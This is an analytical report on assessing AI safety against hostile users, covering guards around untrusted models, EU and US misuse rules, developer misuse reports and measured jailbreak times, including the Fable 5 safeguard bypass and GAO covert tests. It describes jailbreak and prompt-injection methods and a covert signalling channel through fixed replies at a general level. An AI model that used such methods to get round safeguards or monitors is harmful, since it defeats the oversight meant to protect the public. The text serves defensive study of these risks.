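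Khlaaf's version of the ODD describes each use in five categories. This is how it records one hazard, a skin cancer classifier whose training data contains too few pictures of darker skin:

| Category | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Human health |
| Users and other people involved | End user |
| Part of the system where the hazard arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Race |
| Assets | Data |

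Assessors combine entries from the categories and ask what could go wrong. Khlaaf lists 17 applications, and for each one, the main entries in the other four categories give 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations. Many will be irrelevant to a given product, but the number helps explain why Khlaaf wants assessors to take one application at a time.

Each hazard then gets a severity rating and a frequency rating. The classifier's hazard is rated "critical" and "probable". Khlaaf concedes that estimating how often AI systems fail is an open problem and leaves it to other research. Knowing the application helps an assessor judge how bad a failure would be, but not how often users who search for failures will find them.

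In Khlaaf's account, safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers try to protect the system from hostile surroundings, chiefly by preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A chatbot that explains how to build a weapon may leak no secrets and keep running normally, so a security assessment could miss the problem. Khlaaf therefore treats a threat as one kind of hazard and includes the study of attackers in a wider safety assessment, whereas EASA asks for a separate assessment.

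### Simple guards around an untrusted model

If the application determines which outcomes are unacceptable, engineers can try to block those outcomes without having to make the model itself reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers train and test the model until they are willing to rely on it.

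Catastrophic failures in a commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion hours of flight, and demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Aircraft engineers manage with far fewer tests because they understand the design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to understand neural networks this well. Partly for that reason, they would surround the network with a guard, a simpler component that engineers can check by conventional methods.

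They describe an unmanned aircraft that is flown by a learned model and is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system monitors its position, and an ordinary guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays. The safety claim depends on these two systems and the choice of airspace, not on the model's reliability.

A self-driving car is harder to guard. The guard has to locate pedestrians, and recognising them usually takes another neural network, which can also be wrong. Engineers could use a conventional radar with emergency braking instead, but this would prevent only some accidents and might brake abruptly when there is no danger. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that designers sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. For example, an automated shuttle bus on its own closed track would not need sophisticated vision.

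Some outputs can be checked after the model produces them. If a model writes a railway timetable, a short program can confirm that no two trains occupy the same platform at the same time. If the program checks everything that matters, it makes no difference how the model arrived at the timetable or whether somebody tried to sabotage it through the prompt.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives similar advice about agents, which are models that can use software tools to read files, send email or spend money. Nobody knows how to make agents fully resistant to hostile text in the documents they read, so Rescorla recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious" and assuming it will do whatever its tools allow.

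### A bank assistant under any prompt

Suppose a bank offers an assistant with a single tool, which reads the logged-in customer's balance. The tool takes the account number from the login and ignores any number in the conversation. No prompt can make this assistant move money or reveal another customer's balance, because the program around the model has no function that does either.

The bank can state the bound in general terms. Let h(y, s) be the harm that output y does in situation s, where an output can be a reply or an action. If the program lets through only the outputs in a set Y, then for every prompt

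harm ≤ the largest h(y, s), over every y in Y and every possible s.

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bank does not need to list prompts, estimate their frequencies or estimate anyone's skill. The bound must still allow for the worst situation, because an attacker may get the model to choose a permitted output at the wrong moment.

How useful the bound is depends on what the program permits.

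| What the program permits | Worst result under any prompt |
|---|---|
| Reading the balance and showing any text the model writes | No money moves, but the reply may contain a false balance or dangerous instructions |
| Reading the balance and showing one of four fixed replies | The customer sees the wrong one of the four |
| The same, plus transfers of up to $100 a day to payees the customer has saved | A saved payee receives $100 a day that the customer did not mean to send |
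| The same, plus transfers of any size to anyone | The customer loses the whole balance |

The first row shows that limiting a model's tools does not limit what it can say. The second row limits that too, by having the model choose among four sentences written by the bank, one of which contains a figure that the program copies from the bank's records. An attacker with complete control of the model could still use the choice of sentence as a code. Each choice carries two bits, and a letter or space needs almost five, so spelling out 2,000 characters would take nearly 5,000 messages, or more than three months at 50 messages a day. Compression would shorten this, but using a search engine would still be much faster.

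In the third row, the limit has to apply to the day's total. If it applied to each transfer, an attacker could repeat the transfer until the account was empty. The bank also has to consider all its customers together. If the model reads payment references, a fraudster could send a cent to each of a million customers with hostile instructions in the reference. The worst-case loss is then $100 million a day, even though no customer loses more than $100. The bank could limit total transfers across all customers, or stop the model from reading references.

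These claims still depend on the login system and the program that enforces the limits. Both can have bugs, and attackers will look for them. But the program may be a few hundred lines long, and engineers can check it to a higher standard than a large language model by reading it, testing it and perhaps proving it correct.

### When the harmful output is information

A public assistant that answers free text has no such bound. Its users want essays, recipes, translations and explanations of chemistry, so Y must include almost any text. The largest harm in Y is then whatever the most dangerous text could do, which is too high a limit to be useful in a safety claim. Removing the assistant's tools does not lower this limit enough, because the person who reads the reply can act on it.

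The provider could remove dangerous texts from Y, but it would need a way to recognise them. A conventional program can check whether a position is inside a block of airspace, but only another learned model can check millions of replies a day for danger. Attackers can search for that model's mistakes too, so the provider still has to say how often they succeed or how hard it is for them to succeed, which is the question the limits were meant to avoid.

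Bloomfield and Rushby similarly conclude that general rules built into guards cannot provide assurance for general-purpose models, largely because a guard needs accurate information about the situation to apply them. For instance, a guard that receives a request to rewrite an essay may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker improving their own work from a student disguising someone else's.

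Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that even a model that never breaks its own rules would be open to misuse, because many harmful projects need only harmless text. For example, a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link, might say that a project is due today and ask the reader to click. The text is ordinary, and the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

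By this argument, even a perfect classifier of texts wouldn't give a public assistant a useful bound, because the harm h depends on both the text and what the user does next. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Complete instructions for a weapon seem closer to the exceptions than to the phishing email, since the text supplies much of what a malicious reader lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that most questions someone would ask while developing such a weapon are ordinary questions about biology.

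Researchers who favour assessment in context also support assessing the model itself. McDermid and colleagues expect existing regulators to oversee models within their own industries, such as a model that plans ships' routes. They suggest that a national AI regulator take responsibility where people use a general model directly, for example to influence an election. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) place the argument about a general-purpose model inside a larger safety case for the whole system. In a footnote, they suggest that a model's role in that system may be as a "publicly accessible knowledge source". This role specifies a use but excludes hardly any questions or answers.

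### Stopping the harm further along

If providers cannot limit the text, society can make it harder to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be placed where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They also expect misuse to be easier for providers to identify afterwards than to prevent, because an investigator can study hundreds of queries from one account and may have evidence of an actual attack.

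Rescorla makes the same recommendation for a different reason, holding that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical. Safeguards on models that a company runs on its own computers are modestly effective, but attackers keep finding ways round them. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, whose internal numbers are public, and run it without the provider's filters. Its training to refuse harmful requests is easy to reverse with little loss of ability, and altered copies of popular models are already widely available. At best, Rescorla argues, safeguards on the leading models force well-funded attackers to pay for their own computing and accept slightly worse results.

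This argument is weaker for less determined people, who may give up after two refusals and never download another model. A leading model may also be able to help with tasks that open-weight models cannot yet help with. The safeguard then delays attackers until open models catch up, which gives others time to prepare.

How well outside defences work depends on what the attacker lacks. Rescorla mentions an experiment in which two physicists with doctorates designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature. Obtaining the nuclear material would have been much harder, so controls on it protect people even if a chatbot answers every question. Many ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are easier to buy, and the difficulty is more in laboratory technique. Rescorla cites some evidence that models can outperform experts at answering questions about biological technique. In 2024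 Narayanan and Kapoor played down the danger, arguing that information was already available and the practical steps were the hard part. Their argument weakens as models get better at teaching those steps.

A developer who relies on outside defences also has to check that the assistant does not weaken them. Suppose 1,000 people obtain dangerous instructions, and controls on materials stop 99% of them, leaving 10. If the assistant also explains how to avoid the controls, and the controls then stop only 90%, 100 people remain. The developer cannot separately measure the probability that the assistant gives the instructions and the probability that the controls fail, then multiply them, because the same jailbreak affects both.

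Outside defences can also be slow. Software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws in their products, but Rescorla expects attackers to find many of the same flaws before the repairs reach users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the burden also falls largely on people other than the developers. Now that anyone can generate a realistic video, everyone has to learn new ways to judge whether a video is genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear part of this burden but see no legal way to make them do so.

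### What narrow use costs

The bank assistant with four replies is safe largely because it does so little. A customer who asks why a payment failed, or whether to pay off a loan early, is told to call the bank. Each added function helps more customers but also makes the worst possible outcome worse, a trade-off Rescorla describes as unavoidable for agents. A business can often accept the trade-off because it knows which few tasks its customers need.

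Providers of public assistants can object that general use is the product. People pay for an assistant that will help with a lease, a chemistry lesson, and questions that nobody at the company thought of. Approving one application at a time would exclude those unforeseen questions. Khlaaf answers that it would be unproductive and contrary to established safety practice to assume that engineers must first solve the problem of evaluating a model for every conceivable task. This is a good reason to start with narrow products, but a provider that has already released a general product cannot use it to support any claim about that product.

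The provider also has to enforce narrow use. Writing in the terms that an assistant is for medical advice only doesn't limit what it can be used for if it passes every message to a general model and returns whatever comes back. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such a system should be unable to ask its underlying model for instructions on making chemical weapons. If patients choose symptoms from a form and receive one of a fixed set of leaflets, a simple program can ensure this. If they describe their symptoms in their own words and get a written answer, the provider needs a classifier to keep the conversation on medicine. Even a perfect classifier would have to let through some questions about poisons, because some of them are medical questions.

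A provider can combine the two kinds of product by restricting the assistant's tools but not its text. It might let the assistant discuss anything but require a separate program to approve every payment and enforce a fixed limit. The provider could then guarantee that payments stay within the limit under any prompt. For the text, it would still need a claim about ordinary users, sampled attacks, a stated set of inputs or attackers' effort.

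## Whether hostile use can be left outside the domain of a public system

A provider that cannot limit what its chatbot writes could narrow its promises by declaring attack prompts outside the domain, as a carmaker excludes flooded roads. If the provider then assesses attackers in a separate document, as EASA requires for aircraft, the exclusion only determines which document covers them. The harder question is whether a provider may leave hostile use out of every assessment.

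### The case for excluding it

Every product can be misused in ways its maker is not responsible for. A car's safety case does not show that the car is harmless when a driver aims it at a crowd, and nobody asks a knife maker to prove that knives are safe in the hands of murderers. The person who commits the crime is responsible for it, and the police and courts deal with them. ISO 21448 similarly excludes "feature abuse" by drivers.

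Providers also have practical reasons to leave hostile use outside the domain. A claim about ordinary users is much easier to support than one about everybody, and a provider that had to answer for all misuse might protect itself by making its system refuse to discuss poisons with nurses and chemistry students.

*How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that some providers of general-purpose systems were excluding high-risk uses from their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure to regulation.

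### Why a flooded road is different

A carmaker can exclude flooded roads because the car or its driver can notice the water and stop. Stopping by mistake only delays the trip by a few minutes, and nobody is trying to make a flooded road look dry. In the takeoff example, the component likewise had to recognise inputs outside the model's domain and handle them another way. Engineers who exclude a condition therefore still have to plan for what happens when it occurs.

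A chatbot often can't tell a hostile request from an honest one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that beneficial and harmful uses of biological capabilities are often hard to tell apart. Some hostile use also consists of ordinary office work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a covert Russian campaign in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior. A filter applied only to their requests would probably have found nothing wrong.

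OpenAI had already excluded these people in another way, because it does not allow access from Russia. They got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. The location check failed even though a provider can check location more easily than intention.

Recognising a hostile request isn't always enough to stop it either. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). The safeguards of all four reacted, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the testers got round them with common techniques and obtained workable attack plans, each in less than 12 hours.

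The comparison with knives is also imperfect because a knife maker is not there when somebody misuses the knife, whereas a chatbot provider receives every request and its model writes every answer. A pharmacist is a closer comparison. Nobody expects a pharmacist to catch every poisoner, but a pharmacy could not stop checking prescriptions on the grounds that poisoners are outside its domain.

### A thousand users in a hundred million

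Suppose a service has 100 million users and one in 100,000 is hostile. By excluding these 1,000 people, the provider removes 0.001% of its users from the safety claim and can truthfully say that the claim covers the other 99.999%. How much of the risk it removes depends on how much likelier a hostile user is to cause the harm in question. If h is the hostile share of users and r is this ratio, hostile users cause

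h × r / (h × r + 1 − h)

of the expected harm.

| How many times likelier a hostile user is to cause the harm | Share of the harm that the 1,000 cause |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 50% |
| 10 million | 99% |

The ratio is probably small for a wrong dose of fever medicine, since hostile users are no more likely than parents to ask about it, and excluding hostile use then makes almost no difference to the claim. The ratio could be enormous for an attack with a homemade weapon, because such attacks are almost always deliberate.

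The bottom row could arise if each hostile user had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with the system's help, and each ordinary user had a one-in-10-billion chance. On average, the hostile users would cause one disaster a year and the ordinary users one a century. A provider that excluded hostile users could claim a rate of one disaster a century, while the public faced about a hundred times that rate.

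When few users are hostile, enforcing the exclusion also means flagging many honest ones. Suppose 1,000 of a system's roughly 100 million users are hostile, and a detector finds 99% of them but wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000. It flags 990 hostile users and about 100,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is hostile. For half of the flagged accounts to be hostile, the provider would have to reduce wrong flags to about one in 100,000 honest users, and the detector would still miss ten hostile users.

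### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in EU law

Article 3 of the EU AI Act contains a legal counterpart to the domain definition. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from this purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

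Teichmann explains in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act requires providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider therefore can't escape all responsibility by stating a narrow intended purpose. Unlike ISO 21448, the Act doesn't exclude deliberate abuse from its definition of such misuse. A provider that trains its model to resist jailbreaks would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee them.

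White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of foreseeable misuse for leaving unclear whether the provider, the business using the system or somebody else determines the purpose. The definition of intended purpose seems to answer this, because it refers to the provider's intention. Bertuzzi objects that the concept comes from product safety law and fits general-purpose systems awkwardly. This objection is harder to answer, because if a company advertises an assistant that can help with almost anything, hardly any use departs from its purpose.

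An exclusion can still shift legal duties to somebody else. CEE Legal Matters' version of *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its assistant Copilot. A company that does so anyway would change the system's intended purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow. Regulators can find such a company and make it comply, but they would have much less success with an anonymous attacker. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, EU legislators have delayed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

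### What the Code of Practice requires

The most advanced general-purpose models fall under separate rules. Article 55 of the Act requires their providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that arise from the models' most advanced capabilities. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can do this, and it gives them little scope to exclude attackers.

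Companies that sign the chapter agree to consider how many malicious actors might misuse a model, how capable they are and what motivates them. The chapter also lists "asymmetric impact" as a feature of systemic risks, meaning that a small number of people can cause disproportionate harm, which describes the 1,000 users well.

Several of the commitments concern testing:

- Testers must at least match the ability of the relevant misuse actors to draw out what the model can do, for example by rewording prompts or training the model further.
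- Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks.
- When companies test their safeguards, they must take into account how far people have already got round them and how likely they are to become less effective.

Before release, companies also send the AI Office a report on the model. The report must explain how they assume people will use the model, compare the risks with and without safeguards, and describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing it would no longer hold. A company could state in the report that it assumes no users will be hostile, but its case for release would then depend on an assumption it knows to be false.

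The chapter leaves companies to choose and justify their own criteria, with a safety margin that allows for people circumventing the safeguards, and does not set an acceptable success rate for jailbreaks. It is more specific about outsiders who try to steal a model. Companies must plan for a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attempt. A similar description could cover jailbreakers, though Samwald and colleagues leave companies to write their own misuse scenarios.

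The chapter also allows an exclusion that providers can enforce by giving only vetted users access to a model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists access control among five safeguard practices that it maps across leading developers. A provider that checks identities and employers doesn't have to judge intentions from the text alone. But vetted users can still turn hostile or lose their passwords, and a chatbot open only to vetted users would no longer be public.

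The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act's mandatory duties. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate for that purpose, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way, and by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

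The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

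### US guidance on misuse

The closest US counterpart is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has no legal force. It covers the deliberate use of advanced models to harm public safety, but not accidents, so it addresses the hostile use that a claim about ordinary users leaves out. It recommends that developers identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor misuse afterwards and disclose what they do.

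NIST treats misuse risk as dependent on the model, on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, and on society's other defences. Developers count only the risk that a model adds to what people could already do. This allows some hostile use to be left outside the domain. If controls on materials or existing tools already determine whether an attack succeeds, the model may add little risk even when attackers use it.

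The draft acknowledges that, because the models are general-purpose, developers cannot easily anticipate how people will misuse them. It also notes that developers may lack an attacker's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and that a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical.

The EU Code, by contrast, requires testers to match the relevant attackers at getting answers out of the model, which they can do without building anything. The two documents therefore conflict less than they seem to. It remains uncertain what people could then do with the answers.

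### What developers' misuse reports show

The figure of one hostile user in 100,000 is invented, and developers' misuse reports don't supply a real one because they describe selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which followed three such reports in 2025, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those involved included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. They used Claude for cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, and work on conventional and biological weapons, among other things. Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable and novel it has found and says they "aren't typical misuse".

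Many of these people have little in common with the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) describes an espionage group linked to the Russian state that targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. A safety case limited to novices would not cover this group.

OpenAI published at least three reports on influence campaigns between June and October 2026:

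- *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China.
- *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* covers one group, whose campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences.
- *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* covers two more, one from Russia and one from Iran.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under false names. The reports document only five groups, whose effects differed so much that the number of groups would be a poor measure of harm.

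The number of confirmed operations is a lower bound on the true number. Companies don't detect every operation, and they publish only some of those they detect. The operations they miss are probably the better hidden ones. People who attack with a downloaded model never appear in the figures. Counts of banned accounts are harder to interpret, because one person may open fifty accounts and some banned accounts may belong to honest users.

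A provider can't correct for the hostile users it misses without knowing what share it detects. If it finds 1,000 in a year, the true total is 1,250 at a detection rate of 80% and 10,000 at a rate of 10%. The provider can't tell from its own records which total is closer, because they don't include the users it missed.

### Criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the safety cases AI developers and researchers write for the most advanced models mostly justify the decision to release a finished model, on the grounds that the developer found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for an aircraft's safety. They include the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues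 among those that cover development barely or not at all. That case does provide for monitoring and further attacks by testers after release, so the criticism applies mainly to its treatment of the earlier stages.

Feakins and colleagues explain that established safety management begins by defining the system and its context and identifying the hazards. Calling a chatbot "safe to deploy" to the public skips much of this, because it leaves out who will use the chatbot and for what. A provider that followed the usual order would have to list "a user obtains instructions for a weapon" as a hazard before deciding what to do about it. It would first try to eliminate the hazard, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. It would then reduce the remaining risk with refusal training and filters, and record whatever risk was left.

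Whoever is responsible must then accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. Under the British principle of reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", they may stop when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A provider that excludes hostile use never reaches this decision, so nobody has to justify the risk. However, Feakins and colleagues do not argue that attackers must appear in the safety case itself, and they note that safety cases and security cases have traditionally been separate.

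### Evidence that would settle the question

A provider could run an experiment to test whether it can keep hostile users out of a given system. It would recruit testers to play hostile users, give them ordinary accounts and mix them with honest users who have agreed to take part. The staff running the safeguards would not know which users were testers. The provider would then measure how many testers the service stopped before they got useful help, and how many honest users it blocked. The results would also provide an estimate of the detection rate, which misuse reports lack. GAO's covert tests were a small version of the first half of this experiment.

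Suppose 300 testers try to get through and the service stops them all. By the 3/p rule, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar people would get through, or fewer than 10 of the 1,000 hostile users. With the earlier figures, hostile users would cause less than one disaster a century, which is no more than ordinary users cause. The provider could reasonably leave hostile use outside the domain, as a carmaker does with flooded roads, as long as the service did not block too many honest people.

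If 30 of the 300 testers get through, about 100 of the hostile users would too. They would cause around one disaster a decade, ten times as many as all other users. The provider would then have to keep hostile use inside the domain and make some claim about it. The result also depends on how well the testers represent the attackers. Intelligence agencies are harder to imitate than fraudsters, so a provider might be able to exclude only the fraudsters.

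Excluding hostile use would also be harmless if the system gave attackers no advantage. To test this, researchers could give one group of volunteers the chatbot without its safeguards and another group only a search engine and other existing models, then compare how well each does on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. If the two groups did equally well, attackers would gain little by getting past the safeguards. The provider would have to repeat the comparison for each new model, since a newer model may give attackers an advantage.

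## Whether resistance measured before release predicts resistance afterwards

A provider that forecasts attacks, or describes its system's limits by how much effort an attack would take, relies on testers who work mostly before release. It has to assume that later attackers will resemble those testers. Published jailbreak times and what happened to one model in June 2026 give some evidence on whether this assumption holds.

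### How long experts took

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. To test safeguards, its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

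The same report compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. AISI attacked both with requests about biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. An expert broke the first system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

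Part of this increase arises because inventing an attack takes longer than copying one. If somebody published the seven-hour attack, other people could repeat it in minutes until the developers blocked it.

AISI gives one time for each system, so luck may also have played a part. Suppose the time to a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, as in the simplest model of attacker effort. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the chance of the second taking at least 42 times as long as the first (seven hours against 10 minutes) would be 1/(1 + 42), or about 2%. The improvement is therefore probably real, although AISI picked this pair as an example of progress, which makes luck a little more likely than it would be for a pair chosen at random. The size of the improvement is much less certain. On the same assumption, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two average times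 runs from about 1.1 to 1,600.

More times come from Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk about the AISI team's work.

| What the team compared | Harder to break | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | Over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| Two types of request to the same model | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
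| Recent models from different providers | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

A developer who reports "five hours to a jailbreak" has to name the type of request. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models, whose refusal training is easy to remove, took about as little time to jailbreak as the least defended closed models.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". AISI adds that compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the results as those of controlled tests, not as a prediction.

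Developers also can't count on a more capable model being harder to break. In a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a code or language that the weaker model monitoring it does not. AISI attributes the improvements in resistance mainly to the money and work companies put into their defences. So a good result for one model is some evidence that the company's next model will resist attack, but only if the company puts similar effort into defending it.

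### What a test can bound

The times are upper bounds. Let e(m) be the effort that a breach takes with method m, and let M be the set of methods that the testers tried. Attackers can choose from all methods, including those in M, so

least effort over all methods ≤ least effort over the methods in M.

A tester who succeeds in seven hours has shown that seven hours can be enough, but someone else may know a method that takes ten minutes. That faster method may exist even if the tester fails for seven hours, so the failure doesn't set a lower bound on the effort attackers need. It can support a lower bound only for people who search in the same way. In FAR.AI's experiment, for example, the figure of 330 tries applies only to random search.

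This matters because there is evidence that testers often miss the easiest route. In October 2025, researchers reported that defences that had looked strong against fixed sets of attacks failed when attackers adapted to those defences. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Long tests are informative even when no attack succeeds. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* reports that more than 1,000 hours of external red-teaming and bug bounties on Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026 produced no universal jailbreak. By the 3/p rule, 1,000 hours without one imply with 95% confidence that similar testers would need more than about 330 hours on average to find one.

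The number of hours that attackers will spend after release matters just as much. Suppose assessors treat every breach rate as equally likely before testing, then see no breach in T hours. If the rate stays constant, the chance of no breach in the next kT hours is 1/(1 + k). After 1,000 hours of testing, the chance is 50% for the next 1,000 hours and 9% for the next 10,000. Ten thousand users who each try for an hour would reach 10,000 hours, perhaps on the first day. Most of them would be less productive than a professional tester, and if their hours were a tenth as productive on average, the chance of no breach would be 50% again. These figures are only as reliable as the starting assumption, but they show how soon a popular service can face more attacks than a long test can give assurance about.

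Attackers may also try harder after release than testers did before it. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's abilities would be valuable to many adversaries, including people who could make money from cyberattacks, and that it expected them to try to bypass the safeguards.

### Fable 5 after its release

The first weeks of Fable 5 show how hard it is to decide whether a pre-release result held up. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened. The company released both on 9 June. By 12 June the US government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit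 the vulnerability. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody.

The security expert Bruce Schneier saw this as a plain failure. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he wrote that Fable 5 was supposed to have guardrails against creating cyberattacks, and that people bypassed them within days.

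Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It found in tests that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It had set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it judged that the Amazon technique only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. On 30 June it said that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

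The two sides are judging different claims. One is that Fable 5 would refuse everything its classifiers were set to block, which proved false within three days. The other is that no single technique would unlock a wide range of dangerous help, which the Amazon report did not refute. The second claim matters more for safety, but it had faced little public testing by 30 June because the public had been able to use the model for only three days. The outside evidence was favourable but limited. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

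Some reported jailbreaks are not real. Kovacs reports in the trade publication SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anyone who counts jailbreaks after release therefore has to verify them, and at present this is often done by the company whose safeguards are in question.

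### Where safeguards stood in late 2026

The results since then are mixed. In July, FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but found dozens for Grok 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. However, covert testers from the US Government Accountability Office had bypassed Claude's safeguards in less than 12 hours that spring.

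These results are consistent if a few safeguards, on a few types of request, have become very hard to break while much else remains easy to break. They also suggest that tests may be better at predicting which of two systems will hold out longer than at predicting how long either will last. Companies that invested heavily before release are likely to keep doing so, whereas the number and skill of attackers can change in a week. There are too few cases to be confident about this.

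Newer official figures are scarce. AISI had listed no second edition of its trends report by late November 2026, so its published comparison covers only systems released by October 2025. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do and not how well the safeguards resist attack.

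### Claims that expire

Developers can still use a test result that becomes less reliable over time if they claim only that the safeguards are adequate for the next few weeks. They then watch for new jailbreaks and renew the claim once they have fixed whatever they found. Clymer and colleagues' safety case works this way, with a window of one month. The developer needs to predict resistance only until the next test, but it must learn of failures quickly and be able to respond to them.

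Bounties help with the first requirement. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it is setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock. It also pays substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks and hires outside firms to search public forums and black markets for signs of them. But a bounty attracts only people who prefer the reward to anything else they could do with a jailbreak. If five people find the same jailbreak independently, in random order, and only one of them would report it, there is an 80% chance that someone else finds it before that person does.

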